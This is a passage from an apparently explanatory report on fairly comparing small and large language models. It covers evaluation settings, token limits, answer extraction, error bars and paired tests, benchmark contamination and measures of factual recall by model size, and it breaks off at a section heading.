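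Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much such details affect small reasoning models. They tested six models with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion on AIME 2024, the 40 problems of AMC 2023 (an easier competition), and 500 problems from MATH. Some of their checks used only one or two of the models.

| What they varied | Range | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 runs per model | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
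| Temperature | 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Test software | Two packages | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |
| Output limit | Several limits up to 32,768 tokens | Lower limits hurt, especially on long problems |
| Prompt | Three formats | Tuned models lost points without a template |

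The published results for such models used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore retested a larger group of models on one type of graphics card with one software package. They used suitable templates and the best temperature and top-p for each model, and averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the other tests. The output limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math.

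Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but many of the reported gains disappeared in the retest. Only DeepScaleR was robustly better than the original model across the tests, scoring 37.0% against 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% against 22.3% on AIME 2025. The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement, despite reported gains of 10–15%. II-Thought and FastCuRL made modest gains on AIME 2024 that largely failed to carry over to AIME 2025.

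Gains from reinforcement learning held up better under the same conditions when training started from a base model, though the resulting models mostly scored below the base model's official tuned version. Gains from fine-tuning on the reasoning of larger models held up best. OpenThinker-7B, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

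The study included no large models, so it can't show how much the gap between small and large models would change with test settings. But if settings alone can shift a small model's AIME score by 5 to 15 points, a lead of a few points over a model tested under different settings is weak evidence of a real difference. The gains from distillation held up in the study, which is relevant because many small reasoning models depend on distillation.

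Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. This is fairer than using one temperature for all of them if the tester tunes on questions that aren't in the test. Otherwise, the model that gets more tuning attempts has an advantage.

Later work suggests that the effect of hardware is usually smaller than those 8 points. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports running a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two graphics cards. The outputs differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. The cards shared an architecture and the server software was designed to give consistent results, so a small difference in accuracy was more likely. The effect in the earlier study was probably also magnified because AIME has only 30 questions.

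The inference engine, the software that runs the model, may be a bigger concern. Verma cites a result from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), in which one distilled reasoning model's GSM8K scores spanned 16.6 points across five engines. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the spread. Some of it came from default settings that a user could correct. The simplest precaution is to run both models on the same engine and check its default settings for each model.

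### How an output limit penalizes longer answers

Testers usually cap the number of tokens in an answer to save time and memory. If the model reaches the cap before giving its answer, the question normally counts as wrong. In Verma's GSM8K experiment, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers, and the model scored 51.6%. With a cap of 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and the score was 92.0%. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens didn't improve the score, but it took almost no extra time or memory because the average answer grew only from 290 to 293 tokens.

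*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates finished answers from those that the cap cuts off. If the cap cuts off a share c, the score is

s = (1 − c) · a + c · b,

where a is the accuracy of the finished answers and b that of the others. With 512 tokens and reasoning mode on, the paper found a = 99.0% and b = 31.8% on GSM8K.

Suppose two models both have these accuracies, but the cap cuts off 5% of the large model's answers and 40% of the small one's. The large model then scores 95.6% and the small one 72.1%, a gap of more than 23 points that comes entirely from length. In practice, a higher cap might not close the whole gap, because the unfinished problems tend to be harder.

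In a programming comparison from *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna never did. Qwen scored 66.8% and Luna 70.4%. Raising Qwen's limit to 250,000 tokens increased its score to 70.0%, which reduced the gap from 3.6 points to 0.4.

Raising the token limit doesn't always let a model finish its answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model ran past 32,000 tokens, it usually ran past 64,000 as well. It is reasonable to count such answers as failures. Doubling the limit on a small sample will show whether more tokens would let a model finish.

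The token limit matters more in reasoning mode, since the model may use all its tokens before it starts the answer. This happened to Qwen3-8B in Verma's test with a 256-token limit, where it scored only 8.4% with reasoning on. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that turning on reasoning for Qwen3 models without raising the limit often lowered scores on three of six datasets.

The same token cap can limit two models differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) capped visible output at 8,192 tokens but didn't count the hidden reasoning of models such as o3. It didn't record how often each model hit the cap, so readers can't tell how much the difference affected the results.

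### Three fair rules for reasoning length

The tester can run each model with the reasoning mode and sampling settings its maker recommends, and with a token limit high enough for it to finish its answer. This shows how well each model performs when used as intended, which is what most people want to know first. But it leaves out cost, so the tester should also report how many tokens each model used.

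Giving both models the same token allowance shows which does better when answers have to stay within a certain length. Cutting the models off at the limit is a poor way to test this. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score fell from 62.4 to 31.9 when a cap stopped it at 2,048 tokens. Versions trained to reason more briefly used about as many tokens as the capped model and scored 61.0 and 62.3. If a model has a setting for shorter reasoning, the tester should use that before imposing a cap.

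**Equal computation.** The smaller model may write more, because each of its tokens costs less. This shows which model makes better use of a fixed amount of computing. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the approximate number of operations per token as

2M + 4LDt,

where M is the number of parameters excluding the vocabulary, L the number of layers, D the width of each layer and t the number of tokens so far. By the first term alone, a dense 4-billion-parameter model can write eight tokens for every one from a 32-billion-parameter model.

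The second term becomes important in long answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and a width of 2,560, the first term is 8 billion operations. After 20,000 tokens the second is about 7.4 billion, so each new token takes almost twice as much computation as at the start. The second term usually adds proportionally less to a larger model's computation, so the small model's real allowance is less than eight to one.

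Comparing models at equal size can give the opposite result from comparing them at equal computation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to reason with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The reasoning models did better at the same size, but wrote 7 to 15 times as much. With computation held equal, the ordinary models generally did better, although the reasoning models came close to or matched them on open-ended tasks. A larger model with reasoning turned off is therefore also worth considering when the computing budget is fixed.

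A code interpreter can do a model's arithmetic and a search engine can supply missing facts, so these tools change what a test measures. Both models should have the same tools or none. If the intended use involves tools, the test is worth running with and without them.

### Extracting and marking the answer

The rule for finding the final answer in a model's text can also change the model's score. Verma saved one set of GSM8K answers from Qwen3-8B and applied three extraction rules to it. Taking the last number gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

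The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show which size loses more. Untuned and very small models probably follow a format less consistently, so they would be at greater risk. The tester can check this by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong for each model.

In mathematics, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2, prevents most marking errors. The same grader, whether a program or a language model, should mark both models' answers, and a person should check some of its decisions.

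### How VibeThinker-3B's scores were compared

The comparison between VibeThinker-3B and much larger models didn't meet these conditions. Xu and colleagues ran their own model at temperature 1.0 and let it write up to its maximum output length. They averaged 64 runs on most mathematics tests, 16 on knowledge tests and 8 on programming tests. They graded the mathematics using both a program and a language-model judge. They took the other models' scores from published reports, public leaderboards and official records, so those scores may reflect different prompts, limits and graders.

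Averaging 64 runs made the score more precise without inflating it, whereas reporting the best of 64 would have inflated it. Letting the model finish is also fair under the first rule above. The judge is a more plausible source of bias, since it may accept correct answers that another team's program rejected. That should matter little on AIME, where every answer is an integer, but could matter on tests with more complicated answers.

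Copied scores aren't necessarily too low, because makers have an incentive to test their own models under good conditions. Retesting a rival's model badly can be worse than copying its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked several reinforcement learning papers against official and standardized results, and found signs that the papers had understated how good their starting models were.

The protocol mainly makes close rankings unreliable. On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3%, DeepSeek V3.2 94.2%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 93.3%, but nobody can tell from these figures whether VibeThinker-3B is the best of the three. The broader finding still holds, since all three scores are close to the test's ceiling.

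VibeThinker-3B's shortfall on GPQA Diamond is also fairly certain. It scored 70.2% against Kimi K2.5's 87.6%, and better settings for Kimi would only widen the gap. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so another team could resolve much of the uncertainty by running both models with the same prompts and grader.

### Settings to record and publish

A model's name is not enough to repeat a test, because its maker can update the files behind it. The configuration in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) left the versions unspecified, and the researchers later had to look for evidence of them in saved copies. *SyntaxBench* (2026) sets a better example, with separate output limits for reasoning and non-reasoning modes and a planned record of the hardware and software behind each run. A useful record includes:

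- the exact version of each model, and any quantization
- the test version, full prompts, worked examples in order, and chat templates
- the answer format and, for cloze scoring, the length correction
- temperature, top-p, seeds and number of runs
- reasoning mode, tools, output limit, average tokens used and share of answers cut off
- the inference engine, its version and the hardware
- the extraction rule and grader, including any judge model and its prompt
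- the source of every score that the tester copied from elsewhere
- the models' complete outputs, so that others can mark them again

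## Telling a real difference from chance and from training on the test

Even under identical settings, one model can outscore another by luck or because its training data contained the test questions. Xu and colleagues list VibeThinker-3B at 70.2% on GPQA Diamond and Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size, at 76.2%. The test has only 198 questions, so the overall scores alone are not enough to tell whether the 6-point gap is real.

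### Two sources of noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have written. A score then varies for two reasons. Another 198 science questions of the same kind might suit the model better or worse. The model's answers are also random, so it may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. If the model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

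(V + R/K) / n,

where V measures how much its chance of success varies between questions, and R is the average variance of repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs shrink only R/K, while extra questions shrink everything.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of that chance across questions, V, is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs on the same question, R, is 1/6. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

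Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers repeatable, but in this example it doesn't make the score more reliable. If the questions are true-or-false, the model always correctly answers the ones it used to get right more than half the time, and always misses the rest. V rises to 1/4, which equals the previous sum of V and R.

The choice of questions adds no noise only when the test contains every question the user cares about. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Most people comparing two models want to know how the models will do on questions outside the benchmark, so they need an error bar that covers both the choice of questions and the randomness in the models' answers.

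### Error bars for a score and for a gap

When each question gets one answer, right or wrong, the standard error of a score p is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. On GPQA Diamond, this gives a standard error of 3.3 points for VibeThinker-3B and 3.0 for Qwen3.5-4B. For the gap between two separate scores, the standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²),

or 4.4 points, so the margin is 8.7 points. The observed gap of 6 points is well inside it. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time.

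The true margin of error is probably smaller than 8.7 points. Xu and colleagues averaged 16 runs of VibeThinker-3B, which removes most of the noise caused by its answers varying between runs. The formula also doesn't account for both models answering the same questions.

### Comparing two models question by question

A paired test makes use of that fact. For each question, the tester subtracts one model's mark from the other's to get a difference d, and then calculates

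SE = √(Var(d)/n).

A hard question that both models miss no longer adds to the noise, because the difference between their scores on it is 0. Only questions on which the models disagree matter much. The two GPQA Diamond scores correspond to about 139 and 151 correct answers, a gap of 12 questions or 6.1 points. If each model had answered each question once, the margin would depend on the number of disagreements as follows.

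| Questions on which the models disagree | Only Qwen3.5-4B right | Only VibeThinker-3B right | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 | 8 | ±5.2 points |
| 38 | 25 | 13 | ±6.0 points |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | ±7.6 points |
| 78 | 45 | 33 | ±8.7 points |

If the two models' successes were independent, we would expect about 78 disagreements, which is why the last row matches the unpaired margin. The gap would be statistically significant with 38 or fewer disagreements.

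Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's own score. Here that implies a margin of 5.9 to 6.4 points, so the 6-point gap is borderline. Averaging several runs would narrow the margin further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass an unpaired test with one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

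Pairing may help less when the two models are very different. It works because most models tend to fail on the same questions, but a small model trained heavily in mathematics and a large general model could easily fail on different questions.

A tester can also estimate in advance the smallest gap that a test would reliably detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real gap, Miller's formula is

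δ = 2.8 × √((W + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B)/n),

where W is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. In an example with 198 questions, Miller takes R as 1/6 for each model and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their chances. The smallest detectable gap is then 12.9 points with one run and 6.8 with ten. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, but he uses 1/9 for W where his assumptions give 1/12.) Even unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.7 points, so a 6-point gap is close to the limit of what GPQA Diamond can show.

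Xu and colleagues publish only total scores, so nobody can do the paired test from their report. But both models are open-weight, so anyone with a graphics card could run them on the 198 questions and compare the answers.

### Small tests and scores near 100%

Chance matters more on AIME, which has only 30 problems. The standard error of VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% on AIME 2026 could be as high as 4.2 points. Averaging over 64 runs reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but not the noise from having so few problems.

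*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) shows that a score can remain noisy even when a model answers each problem many times. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base scored 8.4% on AIME 2026 with 32 answers per problem, and its 95% margin was still ±8.1 points. One answer per problem would have given a margin of about ±10 points. Treating all 960 answers as independent would have given ±1.8 points, which is far too narrow.

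Published error bars often cover only the variation in a model's answers to the same problems. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (2026) reports a standard error of about 1 point, based on ten answers to each problem, for a model that scored 89.3% on AIME 2025. The paper correctly describes this as a measure of stability under random sampling, but then treats improvements well above it as statistically meaningful. The standard error could be as high as 5.6 points if it also accounted for the choice of problems.

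The standard formula also breaks down near the ceiling. It would put VibeThinker-3B's score between 86% and 103%, and a model that solved all 30 problems would have a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it assumes that average scores follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. That is a small error, so the formula seems good enough for a first look at GPQA Diamond, but they recommend alternatives that cost almost nothing extra. One is the Wilson interval,

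(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. For a single run with 28 of 30 problems correct, it extends from 79% to 98%. For a perfect run, it extends from 89% to 100%, so a model that misses one problem in ten could still get a perfect score by luck. The differences of about a point between VibeThinker-3B and much larger models on AIME 2026 are far below what 30 problems can normally resolve.

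### Related questions and repeated attempts

The formulas so far assume that each question is independent. Reading tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss all of them. Miller corrects for such clusters with

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)),

where s_i and s_j are the marks for two different questions, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum runs over all such pairs within the same cluster. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, it raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

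VibeThinker-3B's results on recent LeetCode programming contests need the same correction. Xu and colleagues report that 123 of its 128 submissions passed, or 96.1%. The submissions covered only 32 problems, four from each of eight contests, and the model tried each problem four times, so they are not 128 independent trials.

Treating the submissions as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points. But four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in one contest, where eight of the 14 models in the comparison passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. Most likely, each of those eight failed the same hard problem four times. If VibeThinker-3B did, its standard error clustered by problem is about 3.1 points. GPT-5.2 passed 122 submissions, only one fewer than VibeThinker-3B, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

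A table of 14 models contains 91 pairs. If all the models were equally good, four or five of those pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.05% here. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies the correction to every pair of models on several tests, including GSM8K, AIME and MMLU. Someone who chose one small and one large model in advance has only one comparison per test and needs little or no correction.

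### How training on the test can distort the gap

A statistically significant difference in scores can still be misleading, because statistics can't correct for contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Most benchmarks are public, and websites copy their questions, so a developer can include them in the training data without meaning to. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using its questions, by collecting training problems in the same style or by trying many versions of the model and releasing the one that scores best.

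Contamination might flatter small models more, because they have more to gain. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a share m, independently of whether it can solve them. Its score is

a + (1 − a)m,

so memory adds (1 − a)m. A small model that solves 60% and has memorised 10% gains 4 points. A large one that solves 95% and has memorised 30% gains only 1.5, although it remembers three times as many answers.

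*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews contrary evidence from experiments in which researchers deliberately put test questions into the training data. Larger models benefited more from the leaked questions, as did models that saw them more often. But one of the main experiments covered only models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, which probably couldn't solve many of the questions without having trained on them.

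The two views are compatible, because the effect of contamination depends on how much room the larger model has to improve. On an easy reasoning test, it may have almost none. On a hard recall test, the large model might answer 50% of the questions correctly without contamination and the small one 10%. At the same rates of memorisation as before, contamination adds 15 points to the large model's score and 9 to the small one's, which widens the gap.

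Tuning to a test's style seems more likely to favour small models because, as Epoch cautioned, makers of small open models have more reason to optimise for a few benchmarks. But there is little direct evidence on how much this matters at different model sizes.

### Testing on new questions

The clearest check for training on the test is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, known as GSM1k, without using language models.

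The new problems had to be as hard as the GSM8K problems, because otherwise a drop in scores could reflect a difference in difficulty rather than training on the test. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

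| Models | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Worst models tested | Up to 8 points |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 6 points |
| Phi and Mistral families | A drop at almost every size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama | The same pattern, but weaker |
| Mistral Large | None apparent |
| Gemini, GPT and Claude | Little or none |

Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Chance alone could explain a drop of up to about 4 points for a model like this, so its GSM8K score probably overstated its ability. It still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

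Mistral Large is the most informative case. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test out of the training data for its largest model but not for its smaller ones. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even when it has seen the answers in training, so the leak does not raise its score. This explanation matches the calculation above.

Leaked questions don't explain all the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions reached it through the model that graded its reasoning during training.

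These results are now mainly of historical interest because GSM8K is too easy for current models, but a similar pattern has appeared on harder problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base model. On AIME 2025, it scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for the base model. Each year's test has 30 problems, so this evidence is only suggestive, and the 2025 problems were harder.

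VibeThinker-3B shows no such drop, with 91.4% on AIME 2025 and 94.3% on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues also removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, although this method misses paraphrases. The LeetCode contests are better evidence. The last of them took place about two weeks before the team published its report, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the model's programming results. But we can't tell from new contest problems whether a model has been tuned to contest problems in general.

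### Altered questions and tests of memory

Altering an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. In the AIME problem about bases, for example, the task is to find the sum of the bases b in which "17" divides "97", which is 70. If the numbers are changed to "15" and "95", then b + 5 must divide 40, so b is 15 or 35 and the answer is 50. The method is the same, but a model that has only memorised "70" will get the altered question wrong. Since every altered question has an original, the tester can use a paired test to see whether a model's score fell, and then check whether the small model's score fell further than the large one's.

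*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) changed the question format instead. It tested 14 models, including a smaller and a larger one from each of six providers, on 3,076 medical questions. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller models scored 8.7 points lower than the larger ones. "Smaller" is relative, since DeepSeek's smaller model has 284 billion parameters. The two models in a pair can also differ in more than size. Meta's, for example, came out nine months apart.

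When the researchers removed the answer options, the average score across all models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Guessing explains little of this drop, because correcting 82.3% for guessing among four options still leaves about 76%. But the options also help a model rule out wrong answers, and some questions are vague without them, so the drop doesn't prove contamination.

To test for memorisation directly, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, where it should have been much lower if their scores depended on memory. This suggests that the models had seen some of the questions but gained little from it. The test is imperfect, since a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options,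 or fail to reconstruct one it has seen.

One result does differ by model size. Every model scored lower on MedBullets, a newer set of clinical cases, than on the older US licensing questions, but the larger models lost 7.7 points on average and the smaller ones 12.3. Training on the older questions could explain the difference, but so could the greater difficulty of the newer ones.

Methods for detecting contamination can also disagree widely. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 MMLU questions for matching text and classed 13.8% as contaminated. When they hid words or answer options and asked six leading models to fill them in, they found signs of memorisation for 72.5% of the questions. A model that knows the subject can often guess a missing word, so the higher figure probably overstates contamination. Their highest rate for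 a single subject, 66.7% in philosophy, may represent only six questions, because the sample averages nine per subject.

### Public and private questions

Keeping the questions private prevents most contamination, and scores on private tests suggest that public tests overstate some models' ability. In 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These lags are based on about 110 cases in which an open model matched a closed model's earlier score.

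These lags compare open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones. Contamination and tuning to public tests could explain why the lag is longer on private tests, and both could also affect small open models. But the private tests also cover different skills, which could be another cause. Testers often run open models on them through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Some makers of closed models have also had access to parts of the private tests, which would make the lag look too long.

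The most useful private test for someone choosing a model is a set of questions from their own work. Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its maker. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues held back some of their problems in case the rest leaked. An open-weight model can run on the tester's own machine, so the questions never have to leave it.

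## Measuring the gap in factual knowledge

Model size affects recall of obscure facts more consistently than it affects almost any other ability that benchmarks test. The measured gap between a small and a large model also depends on how rare the facts are and whether the test rewards guessing.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely options, so a fact with D equally likely values takes log₂ D bits to store. For example, a company's founding year takes about 9 bits if 500 years are equally likely.

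Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented their facts so that they could count the bits exactly. They generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and trained models from scratch on short biographies of them. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person's details come to

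log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits,

not counting the name. From how accurately each model predicted the details, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so one person's details took up roughly 23 parameters.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. A model that has memorised a sequence gives it a higher probability, and a compression program can use those probabilities to store the sequence in fewer bits. The amount memorised is therefore

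H(data) − H(data | model),

where H(data) is the number of bits needed to store the data without the model and H(data | model) is the number needed with its help. Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more data until this difference stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table of capacities had 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 4 billion assumes that it still holds at nearly 600 times the size.

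The two estimates differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted everything a model retained about exact strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, which a model can also learn to use in answering questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure is probably the better guide to factual knowledge. Neither figure holds for all models, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small models trained on random labels.

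At 2 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model can store 8 billion bits, or 1 GB, and a 400-billion-parameter model can store 100 GB. At 3.6 bits, the figures are 1.8 GB and 180 GB. The larger model has 100 times the capacity either way, so this ratio is more dependable than the absolute amounts.

These figures are upper limits, and real models seem to store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could in theory store all of it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the text leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the missing detail. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed on 85% of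 the facts. The 27-billion version still failed on 23%, although 2 bits per parameter would give it almost four times the capacity needed for Wikipedia and the textbooks.

### Why rare facts go first

How much a model knows depends on how often each fact appears in training, as well as on the model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit.

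Irrelevant training text greatly reduces how much factual knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models trained on each fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even models trained on each fact 1,000 times with junk stored slightly less than models trained on it 100 times without. This is likely because each mention changes the parameters only slightly, and training on other text can undo the change before the fact appears again.

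Most facts on the web are rare, so a model with little spare capacity loses them first. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. The difference was much larger for small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

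This also suggests why recall scores tend to rise with the logarithm of size. Suppose a model keeps the facts that appear most often in its training data, and the number it can keep is proportional to its size. Suppose also that a test has 100 questions on the 10 million most common facts, 100 on the next 90 million and 100 on the next 900 million. A model with room for 10 million facts gets the first 100 questions right. It would need to be ten times larger to get the second 100 as well, and ten times larger again to get the third. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same number of points.

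### Recall at seven levels of obscurity

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of the AI assistant company Pine AI tested this relationship on real models using 1,400 questions, divided into seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 generated most of the easy questions, such as who composed the ballet *Giselle*. The hard ones, such as when a little-known university opened or what field a researcher works in, came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists.

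Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models, placing each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. The last column below gives the average gain in the revised version of the paper.

| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7 |
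| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | 14 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 28 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | 30 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 8 |
| 7 | None | 2 |

Tier 1 is too easy and tier 7 too hard to show much of a gap. The gap is widest in the tiers between them, on facts that a model with a few hundred billion parameters can recall but a model with a few billion can't.

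Averaged over the tiers, the line that Li fitted in the revised version is approximately

score = 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. (Li's size estimates for closed models imply the 24.) A 4-billion-parameter model should therefore score about 34% and a 400-billion-parameter model about 66%. The fit covers 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Its R² is 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in their scores.

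The true relationship is probably a little looser. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This removes some ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions on which size matters. Li also left some outliers out of the fit, such as models that refused to answer unusually often. But these choices are unlikely to have created the pattern, because size also accounts for 90% of the variation among ten open-weight models with published scores on SimpleQA, a test that Li didn't design.

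MoE models help to show whether total or active parameters matter more for recall. In the revised version, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in the scores of 41 MoE models, and active parameters explain 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence note that part of this difference is an artefact, because most of the active counts lie between 10 and 40 billion, a range too narrow to explain much of the variation. But they also found that an MoE model with 600 billion total parameters scores like a dense model of that size, not like one with 37 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li's work is consistent with this. In their experiments, dense models stored only 1.3 times as much as 32-expert models of the same total size, which used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. A company that chooses an MoE model to save computation can therefore expect it to recall more than its active count suggests.

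Newer models have hardly improved at recall for their size. The revised version compares 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and finds a gain of 0.13 points per month at a fixed size, with a 95% range from −0.04 to +0.33. If the densing law applied to recall, the gain would be 1.29 points per month. The data don't rule out slow progress, since the top of the range would amount to about 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from nearly doubling in size.

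Li compared this with the scores that makers publish for other tests. For models of a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 points per month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.03 on SimpleQA. This is some of the best evidence that small models are catching up much faster in reasoning than in knowledge. A good GPQA Diamond score for a recent small model is therefore a poor guide to how many facts the model can recall.

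Li's results also show that a fact can be rare even when its subject is famous. For the best-known institutions and places in the revised version, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened. Someone testing a model for medical use would therefore learn more from questions about doses and interactions than from questions about which drugs exist.

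### Faulty questions and hidden score floors

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of closed models' sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

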